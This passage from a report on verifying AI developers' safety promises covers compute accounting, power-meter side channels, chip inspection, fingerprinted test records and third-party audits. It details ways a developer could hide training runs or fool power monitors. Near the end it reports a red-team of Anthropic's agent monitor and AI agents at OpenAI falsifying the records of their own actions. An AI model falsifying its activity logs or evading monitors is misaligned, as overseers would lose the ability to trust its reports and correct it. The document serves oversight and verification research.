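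Leniency does not help if a company avoids finding its own lapses. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A regulator would therefore have to keep the full penalty for skipping a promised test and reduce penalties only for problems that a company finds by looking for them.

One suggestion for voluntary schemes, where there is no fine to reduce, is something like a bond. Each developer would pay money in before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A developer caught hiding a lapse would then lose money even though its promise had no legal force, but someone outside the company would have to judge whether it had acted in good faith.

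## Checking reports against independent records

A developer has more reason to admit a lapse if someone else is likely to discover it. Discovering a lapse usually requires a record that the developer cannot quietly change, such as a cloud company's bill, the readings of a power meter or a dated copy of a web page. A single record rarely proves that a company broke a promise, but it can show an outsider that the company's report conflicts with other evidence.

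In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of computing power were what the developer claimed and that the developer left no uses out. They are writing about agreements between countries on projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, but a regulator faces the same two tasks with a company. Omissions are harder to find than false entries, because an examiner can test an entry, but an accurate report on nine projects looks the same whether the company ran nine or ten.

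### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. A company with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 24 × 7 × 13, or 218.4 million, chip-hours in a quarter of 13 weeks. It can account for them much as it accounts for money. In this invented example, the figures are rounded:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 98.3 | 45% |
| Serving customers | 65.5 | 30% |
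| Safety research | 21.8 | 10% |
| Idle or under repair | 21.8 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 10.9 | 5% |
| Total | 218.4 | 100% |

Legal limits on training usually count operations, so the examiner has to convert. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use this formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in practice they reach only a fraction of that speed, called utilization. The unexplained 10.9 million chip-hours are about 39 billion chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, that would be enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

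That is a large run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, which is still well below the 10^26 at which California's law begins to apply. To hide a run of that size in one quarter, the company would need a gap of about 32%. A steady gap of 5% would take more than six quarters to add up to the same amount.

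Utilization is the hardest number in the formula for outsiders to check, because it doesn't appear on a bill. Suppose a company uses 83 million chip-hours on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. If it reports the chip-hours accurately but claims 30% utilization, the calculated total falls to 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold.

An examiner checking a promise to use a share of compute for safety doesn't need this conversion, because she can compare chip-hours with chip-hours, weighting them if the chips differ in speed. But she also has to establish what the work was for, which is harder than measuring how much there was.

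### Logs, bills and estimates

The most detailed record is the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. It normally lists who started each job, how many chips the job used, and when it began and ended. This information is available almost immediately. But a developer that runs its own scheduler can delete a job from the log, relabel it, or start it on machines that the scheduler doesn't manage. An outsider who receives a copy of the log every night can detect later changes much more easily than one who first sees it at the end of the year, because the changed log would conflict with the earlier copies.

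When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills are a record that the developer didn't write. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor uses cluster logs and billing records to check how much computing capacity a cloud company supplied to a customer. They wrote about enforcing American export controls, and they rate the method's effectiveness as medium. Bills, which typically arrive monthly, can reveal that a developer has understated its total compute. But they charge for reserved chips whether the chips were busy or idle, and they don't show which project used them. They are also less independent when the cloud company has invested in the developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, so a bill for that computing would come from Google itself and wouldn't be an independent record.

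For chips that a developer owns, the inspector can start from sellers' records and count the machines, but even a physical count can mislead. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A developer hiding a training run would instead want inspectors to count too few chips. In both cases, the inspector needs a list of the expected chips from an independent source and has to check that the machines work.

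Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised usage reports, and that inspection findings should match them. Auditors can check usage by sending randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, which is a small calculation with a deadline. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test shows only whether the chip is busy, so the auditor still needs the developer's log to know whether it was supposed to be in use.

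Outsiders with no access to a company can estimate its compute from satellite images and public documents. Baker and colleagues list this method among the less robust supplements to other methods. It may reveal a data centre that the company failed to mention, but it is too imprecise to settle a dispute over a few per cent. In the example, a 20% error in the estimated number of chips would produce an error of 44 million chip-hours, four times the unexplained gap.

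None of these records independently shows that a job was safety research. The bill doesn't show what the compute was used for, and the project names in the scheduler's log come from the developer. An examiner could instead draw 1,000 chip-hours at random from the quarter's log and ask, for each one, which job was running, who requested it and what it produced. If 20% of the compute went to safety, the share in the sample would fall between about 17.5% and 22.5% in 95% of such samples. This needs no new technology, and it would have been precise enough to distinguish OpenAI's promised 20% from the reported 1% or 2%.

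She would still have to decide borderline cases. Training a model to recognise dangerous requests makes the product both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the whole project as safety work. The published list of qualifying projects suggested earlier would settle some of these cases in advance.

### What a power meter can reveal

Power readings appeal to people who design verification systems because they are immediate and an outsider can own the meter. Every operation also uses energy, so it seems a company could not hide much computing from someone who knew how much electricity its machines used.

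*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter alone only weakly constrains hidden computation. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, the voltage and the location of the data. The operator controls all of these, and the meter measures only total power draw.

An invented example shows how a cheat could use that freedom. Suppose a declared job of 100 units of work could honestly use anything from 80 to 100 kilowatt-hours. The company runs it as cheaply as possible, for 80, and spends the other 20 on hidden work. The meter shows 100, which the verifier has to accept. If the hidden work uses a more economical number format and costs 0.4 kilowatt-hours per unit, the company gets 50 units of it. In general:

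hidden work ≤ (highest honest energy − lowest possible energy) ÷ energy per unit of hidden work

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, but a faster number format allows more operations in that time. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform twice as many operations per second in one common 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If the declared 16-bit work takes half of the period, the chip can perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could perform 16-bit operations in the whole period.

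Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a percentage of the work the machine could do in the declared format over the whole period. Their measurements on A100 chips give a worst case of 116%. One schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy hid at least 41%. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same observed conditions, and the strictest of their other restrictions apply, the worst case falls to 5.9%. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work actually ran.

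Even the strictest limit is loose for a large company. At peak speed, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 7.9 × 10^26 operations in a quarter. If the A100 result also applied to these chips, 5.9% of that would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations, about three times as many as could fit in the 5% gap in the chip-hour account.

Power readings are better at revealing the type of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second recordings. The method distinguished training from inference (using a trained model to answer requests) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the result holds against many, but not all, attempts to disguise training.

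Readings from a chip's sensors are easier to collect, but the operator can falsify them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 100 hours of such readings. Of its 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as inference or something other than AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* quotes an accuracy of 98.2% for a method of this kind, falling to 43–87% on the hardest workloads when an adversary disguises them.

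A regulator is unlikely to get a probe on every chip, so the same paper models a single meter for a whole data centre. In a typical large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm that the meter can detect. The paper concludes that hiding the rhythm is possible but expensive. Because these results come from a model, they are weaker evidence than measurements at a real data centre.

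The fastest detection came from a test on a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current the chip drew during its declared work. A monitor then raised an alarm when the current no longer matched the recordings. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

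One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if 100,000 chips each had a monitor that raised false alarms at that rate, the regulator would receive about 11,000 an hour. It would have to ignore single alarms and look for many at once, which is reasonable for large training runs because they use thousands of chips.

The monitor also depends on the operator being honest while the reference recordings are made. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor flagged idle time as suspicious 99.97% of the time, so somebody would notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recordings, the monitor can accept later training as normal and raise no alarm.

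All of these methods rely on training looking different from other uses of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become less useful as developers spend more compute on inference to make their models more capable. A promise to limit training would then cover less of the risk, even if outsiders could check it perfectly.

### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

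In 2023, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what a company had trained, not just how much computing it had done. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The plan uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that works like a fingerprint, because changing any part of the file almost certainly produces a different code. The plan has four steps:

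1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory and calculates their fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the stored fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a transcript. Inspectors then test whether that transcript could have produced those weights.

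The chip has to save copies of the weights at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy. The developer can't easily invent a transcript afterwards, since the transcript would have to lead to the exact weights that the chip saved.

Inspectors need to examine few chips, because a large run has to use many of them, each is likely to store evidence, and one incriminating fingerprint is enough. By Shavit's figures, a company with 100,000 chips would need 771 inspections a year to give a 90% probability of catching a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run more than ten times as large, 60 a year would be enough. These figures assume that each chip saves its weights every ten days on average. By the same formula, catching a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which could fit in the 5% gap, would take about 970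 inspections a year, or 80 a month.

The plan would detect forbidden training, so it would not show whether a company gave enough compute to safety. It also had practical problems, many of which Shavit listed. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, and many lacked the necessary security features. Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much computing as the original, and the result would probably differ slightly. There was also no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt.

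### What later research changed

The work on power readings has made progress on the last of these problems. But monitoring from inside the chip also needs software that can prove it has not been altered and a tamper-resistant way to read the data, and Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither exists yet. They also doubt several cryptographic alternatives, because proofs that a company trained a model as described need the company's cooperation, and a stripped-down "hollow" model using little computation can pass some proofs that a particular model answered a request.

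Baker and colleagues therefore give a large role to equipment outside the chips, such as power sensors and network taps. Companies could add some of this equipment to existing data centres. A network tap copies the data passing between machines so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. They expect that determined cheats could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a lapse and how loyal those people are.

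*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a narrower version of the network tap, which records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. This version could make it hard to send the results of hidden work out of the building unnoticed, but it would not directly prevent the work. Separate trusted machines would have to rerun samples of the recorded work to check them, and someone would have to make sure the building had no secret connections.

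Avellar and Grunewald listed ten methods that the American government could put in place within about a year, none of which resembles Shavit's stored weights. The only ways on the list to check what customers do with their chips are to compare the declared use with the customer's line of business and to carry out the audits of cloud capacity described above. A regulator checking a promise about compute will probably have to rely on logs, bills and purchase records for the next few years.

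### A lasting record of each test

Checking promises about testing requires a different kind of record, because a test uses too little compute to stand out in a developer's total usage. If a dangerous-capability test took 5,000 chip-hours, it would account for about 0.002% of the quarter's chip-hours in the example. The scheduler's log might list it as a job, but neither the cloud bill nor the power meter would show whether it took place.

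Hashes can help here too. Shavit allows for chips to send each fingerprint to a central server that the inspectors trust, and to stop working until the server acknowledges it. A developer could do something similar with its tests. After each one, it would write a record containing:

- the fingerprint of the exact model version
- the date and the version of the test
- the settings, such as the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were switched off
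- the result and the model's full output

The developer would keep the record and send only its fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator or an auditor, on the same day. Suppose the record states that the model completed 62% of the tasks, and someone later changes this to 52% to bring the model below a threshold. An examiner who asks for the record and recalculates the fingerprint will find that it no longer matches the one on file. Nuclear inspectors' sealed declarations work on a similar principle.

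The developer can lodge the fingerprint without disclosing the test's contents, unless the record is very short. In that case, the outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all the likely results and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record prevents this.

The arrangement would quickly reveal a late or skipped test. If a framework requires a test by March 1 and no fingerprint has arrived by March 2, the outsider can ask why. A developer could submit the fingerprint of an invented record, but it would also have to invent the model's full output and keep it ready for inspection.

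A badly done test would still pass this check. If the tester gives the model one attempt when 50 would have revealed the danger, the record is still genuine and its fingerprint will match. The developer could also run the test ten times and submit only the most reassuring result. To guard against this, it could submit its test plan before starting and number every run. An examiner could then compare the run numbers with the job scheduler's log, where ten runs should appear as ten jobs.

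If a developer has to keep the model version whose fingerprint it submitted, an examiner can repeat a weak test on that same version with more attempts or better tools. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the work of verification is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can run the desired tests on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly treats the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate problem from monitoring compute.

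Outside testers provide another check when a company has promised to use them. They know when they received access to the model and which tests they ran. If the company reports three weeks of outside testing but the testers' files show four days, one of the two is wrong.

### How many records to check

An examiner looking for missing test records usually has to rely on a sample. Suppose that a share q of the required records is missing. One random check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − q, and n independent checks all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

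chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − q)^n

This formula gives the earlier figure of 45 checks for a 5% share, because 0.95^45 is about 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance of finding a gap.

| Share of records missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of checks needed when the total number of records is small, because each complete record an examiner rules out raises the chance that the next one is missing. If a company should have 200 records and 10 are missing, 41 checks are enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing record.

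To find missing records, an auditor needs to sample from a list of the records that ought to exist, such as every test that the framework requires for every model version. A sample from the developer's archive would never reveal a gap, because the archive holds only the records that were kept. The developer can shorten the list by calling a new version a minor update, so the auditor should also compare the list with the models that appear in the scheduler's log or on the market.

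If the developer files fingerprints of its test records, the examiner doesn't need to sample for missing records. A computer can check every required test against those fingerprints overnight. The examiner can then save her 45 checks for opening records and judging whether the tests were any good.

### Tracking public releases

A public release gives outsiders evidence that the developer can't take back, because customers are using the model and many people have copies of the announcement. The Midas Project's staff record changes to companies' safety policies, as well as violations, on a public dashboard called Watchtower.

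This kind of work combines the announcement, which gives the release date; the model card, if there is one, which shows which version the company tested; and a saved copy of the framework in force on that date, which sets out what the company should have done. Reviewers can see on the day of release that a model card is missing or late, but they may need days or weeks of reading to find a mismatch between the card and the framework.

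A model card may describe a test that the company did poorly or never ran. Companies can also run tests without publishing them, as Google said it did with Deep Think, so the lack of a published test is good evidence of a broken commitment only when the company promised to publish.

The model's own behaviour is a fourth source. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it the same questions every day. The cumulative-sum test could then distinguish a lasting change in its answers from ordinary variation. Such a change suggests that the company has replaced or retrained the model without announcing it. But the company may only have changed the system prompt or how long the model can think, so the change justifies asking the company questions but doesn't prove a lapse.

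Outsiders can also repeat a company's own test. This works well when a model is far beyond a limit but poorly when it is close. xAI's limit on lying is 50%, and Gallagher reports a result of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released after the coding model that exceeded the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that really lies 49% of the time would score above 50% in about one run in four, so an outsider who repeated the test once and got 51% would not have shown that xAI broke its promise.

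### Why internal deployment leaves so little evidence

When a developer uses a model only internally, it has no release to announce and no customers who could notice a change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a company skipped a test it had promised to run before internal use, a similar delay could mean that people who track releases start looking at least six weeks late. If the company never released the model, they might never look.

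The physical evidence is also poor. Internal use is mostly inference, and a chip draws power in much the same way whether it is processing an employee's request or a customer's. Bills don't separate the two either. A device that records traffic at the edge of a data centre would miss an AI agent that does all its work inside.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to verify the reports it recommends. It suggests that developers disclose the share of their internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. If a report came out every 90 days, that average would leave out about two months of each quarter. A company could use an experimental model heavily in those months and still report a low figure without lying. Averaging over the whole period since the last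 report would include those months.

The paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later use their written reports against them. This argument is persuasive when contradictory evidence is likely to surface. For reports about internal use, that evidence may have to come from an employee or from someone with access to the company's systems.

The company's useful records can include the list of model versions, the permissions for staff and agents to use each one, and the log of when each version was first loaded. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many of the events that should prompt a review, such as a change in an agent's permissions, are visible only inside the developer. They add that a copy of the internal systems built for remote evaluators may not match the ones the company uses.

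Fingerprints could make it easier to check Anthropic's promised 14-day wait before research use. If the company gave an outside party the fingerprint of the finished weights on the day training ended, it could not later backdate the end of training. It also could not start the 14 days early by submitting the fingerprint of an unfinished version, because further training would change the weights and the fingerprint would no longer match the model in use.

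The other date, when research use begins, is harder to verify because Anthropic's own systems record it. The company could enter a later date or leave the first few days out of the log. If those systems sent the outsider a fingerprint of the access log every night, the company could no longer change an old entry without being noticed. It could still leave a use out of the log from the start, and an outsider could discover that only by examining the systems that produce the log or asking the people who used the model.

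### Which lapses each record can reveal

The table assumes outsiders have access to each record. Shavit's stored weights and the fingerprinted test records are proposals, and the speed given for power meters comes from an experiment on one chip.

| Record | Who controls it | Lapses it can reveal | How soon | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Developer | Too little compute for safety; undeclared training; missing test runs | Next day, if shared nightly | Deleted or mislabelled jobs |
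| Cloud bill | Cloud company | Understated total compute | About a month | Doesn't show purpose, or whether chips were busy |
| Power meter | Outsider, if well secured | Undeclared training | Seconds | Disguised work; dishonest reference recordings |
| Satellite images and public documents | Outsiders | Undisclosed data centres | Probably months | Errors far larger than most lapses |
| Stored model weights (Shavit) | Chip software and inspectors | Undeclared or forbidden training | Within 30 days of the end of a run | Needs secure chip software that doesn't exist yet |
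| Fingerprinted test records | Developer keeps the record, outsider the fingerprint | Skipped, late or altered tests | Day after the deadline; alterations when an examiner opens the record | A weak test produces a genuine record |
| Announcements, model cards and saved policies | Public, once published | Missing reports; releases that conflict with the framework | Same day to a few weeks | Unpublished tests; false descriptions |
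| Behaviour of released models | Anyone with access | Unannounced changes; results beyond a promised limit | Days to weeks | Changed instructions; chance variation near a limit |
| Internal access log | Developer | Internal use before a promised test or waiting period | When an examiner sees it | Uses that never entered the log |

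## What outside auditors examine and find

Logs, bills and fingerprinted test records are useful only if someone who can read them compares them with what the company promised. In a compliance review, an independent party makes that comparison. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could work. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance for AI companies, so they borrow most of their methods from older fields such as financial and security auditing.

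### Turning a framework into controls

Companies write their frameworks in general terms, so a reviewer first needs points she can check. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each commitment into objectives, and each objective into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. The company, or a firm it hires, draws up the controls and puts them in place before the review. In one example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, and there are five controls:

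- Two named team members monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model (the list of ways the model could cause harm) every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and records whether the company has implemented them. Testing more controls finds failures sooner on average. If one of the five controls has failed and she tests two, she has a 40% chance of picking the failed one. If she draws a new pair every year and always recognises a failure, the earlier formula gives an average delay of 24 months. Testing all five would cut the delay to six months.

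A company that writes its own controls can make them easy to meet. It could satisfy the first control by listing two names, even if neither person had opened the safety case for months. The reviewer could instead grade the company against the framework's commitments as written, which is cheaper and easier for outsiders to follow but leaves more room for interpretation.

Interpreting the current safety frameworks is a serious problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many commitments were so vague that it was difficult to tell whether the company had kept them. An outside reviewer can report that a commitment is too vague to judge. Homewood and colleagues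 suggest requiring reviewers to list every commitment that needs more precise wording, which a company reporting on itself has little reason to do.

### What the reviewer can look at

The paper sorts evidence into four kinds. The table applies them to a hypothetical promise to test each model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it could show about the test |
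|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Who is responsible for it |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether a procedure exists and someone recorded an approval |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, following a task from start to finish | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the test ran, on which version, and with what result |

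A review that stops at the first two kinds can miss a large gap between what a company documents and what it does. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and its policies for handling incidents, but investigators found that it had left known weaknesses unrepaired.

Operational and technical evidence also give an external audit its main advantage over a self-report. A company can only report lapses it knows about, and it chooses which of those to include. An auditor can repeat a test, check the date of an approval email against a log, or ask an engineer what happened. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management.

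Employees may also withhold information from auditors because they fear retaliation or stand to gain financially from a model's release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, but an auditor who relies on interviews alone could still miss the same information that a self-report would leave out.

Giving auditors access also creates risks for the company. In one case that Homewood and colleagues describe, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what auditors see, although a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

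### Three versions of a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues set out three packages, which companies can mix. The Big Four are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
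| Standard | Framework as written | Short set of controls | Detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failure | No delay to the company's plans | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

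The firms are paired because few people are skilled in both compliance review and frontier AI. The accounting firms have long done compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR know the models but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared.

The minimalist review might reveal that a promised safety committee does not exist, but it would probably miss a skipped test. The company could also schedule the review for a time when it expected to pass. The more ambitious review has a reasonable chance of finding a skipped test, because the reviewer sees internal reports and talks to staff.

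Even the comprehensive review happens only once a year. Homewood and colleagues considered more frequent reviews but thought the extra benefit might not justify the cost. If a lapse began at a random time, the next review would therefore start six months later on average. The public might take longer to learn of the lapse, since it sees only a summary and the detailed results go privately to groups such as government bodies and large customers. The reviewer could write the summary, as often happens in finance, to discourage companies from leaving out bad news.

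### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an external interface; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
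| 2: Moderate | Months | Unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: High | Several years | The internals of all models; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
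| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The two lower audit levels mostly detect errors, and only the upper two aim to detect deliberate deception. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so she might repeat a false claim that it had run a test in her own report. A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, so she could catch the company selecting only the most favourable results.

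Checking OpenAI's 20% pledge would have required at least a level 2 audit, because auditors below that level don't see how the company allocates its compute. Even then, according to the paper, auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust claims about compute, because accounting for it is technically hard.

A level 2 audit costs about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, so fines alone would not persuade a developer to buy one. The paper's strong support for audits deserves some caution because several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models.

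An audit can also give a misleading picture of a company even if its findings are accurate. Developers run many models at once, including internal versions with fewer safeguards. An auditor who examines only the best-known product could give it a clean result while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow.

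### Internal audit

A company can also employ its own auditors, who report to the board and work separately from the teams they examine. These internal audits can end the detection delay, even if the public learns nothing.

Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. They suggest quarterly or half-yearly audits after a serious incident or for the riskiest areas, and unscheduled reviews when a new problem appears. Software can check some controls continuously, such as who has access to a system, but someone then has to audit the software.

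Internal auditors can see sensitive material without taking it out of the company, so they can often look deeper than outsiders. But they are less independent. Outsiders may view their work as "marking one's own homework", and an auditor recruited from a safety team may end up judging controls that she helped design.

Some companies combine internal and external auditors. Anthropic had both its own staff and METR review a report on the risk that Anthropic's models could sabotage the company's work. METR based its assurance mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them, so this kind of external review still depends heavily on self-reporting.

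Internal audit seems to play a small role in most companies' published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a zero on whether their frameworks involve internal audit. Some companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention.

### The first assessments inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface before release. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two embedded assessments.

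In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

This is the clearest example so far of an outsider finding something that a self-report could not have contained. But METR was testing how well the monitoring system worked, not whether Anthropic had followed its framework, and a weakness in monitoring does not necessarily mean that Anthropic broke a commitment.

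The assessment also covered only some of the monitoring, and METR's report does not mention any test of whether staff reviewed the system's warnings in time. It was a single visit, with only a tentative plan for another. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but the report describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused to act.

The second assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six to clarify how OpenAI had put together its data and to address limitations in earlier drafts of their report.

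The evaluators worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had too few people to read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This analysis alone cost about $400,000 in computing fees, which is within the range that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for an entire level 1 audit.

The evaluators also could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. By their estimate, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions. An auditor reviewing a year of logs could also be working from incomplete or falsified records, even if no one at the company had lied to her.

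The terms of publication favoured OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, though the published report explained how significant the redactions were. METR's later report covering the Anthropic visit was less clear on this point because it did not mark each place where it left out supporting context.

### Yearly audits in law and in company promises

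According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks their compliance with the section of the law that includes the duty to publish a safety framework. If each yearly audit has an 80% chance of detecting a continuing lapse, as assumed earlier, the lapse will last nine months on average before an audit finds it.

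By May 2025, before the law required something similar, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic's February 2026 framework provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but these may not check compliance, because an expert can find a report's account of the risks convincing without checking whether the company did everything it promised. The signatories of the White House Accord have to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 but have left open how thorough the audits will be.

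### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access can still have reasons to overlook a lapse. If the company chooses and pays her, she may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. Homewood and colleagues note that small audit firms may feel this pressure most, because one large client can provide much of their income. An auditor also benefits from a reputation for honesty, but her concern for it protects the public only if someone is likely to discover that she was too lenient.

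Even AI evaluators that charge no fee depend on developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A company can withdraw this access, much as it could withdraw a fee.

Developers also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

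An auditor's other business with the developer can create a further conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture already had an arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. The companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. If its evaluators offend Anthropic, Accenture could lose the promotional work as well as the evaluation contract, though this doesn't show that the evaluators will be lenient.

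The proposed remedies address different sources of pressure:

- **Choice:** Standard terms for audits would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- **Payment:** At levels 3 and 4 of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the money has to come from someone other than the company under audit. One way to do this would be a fund to which all developers contribute.
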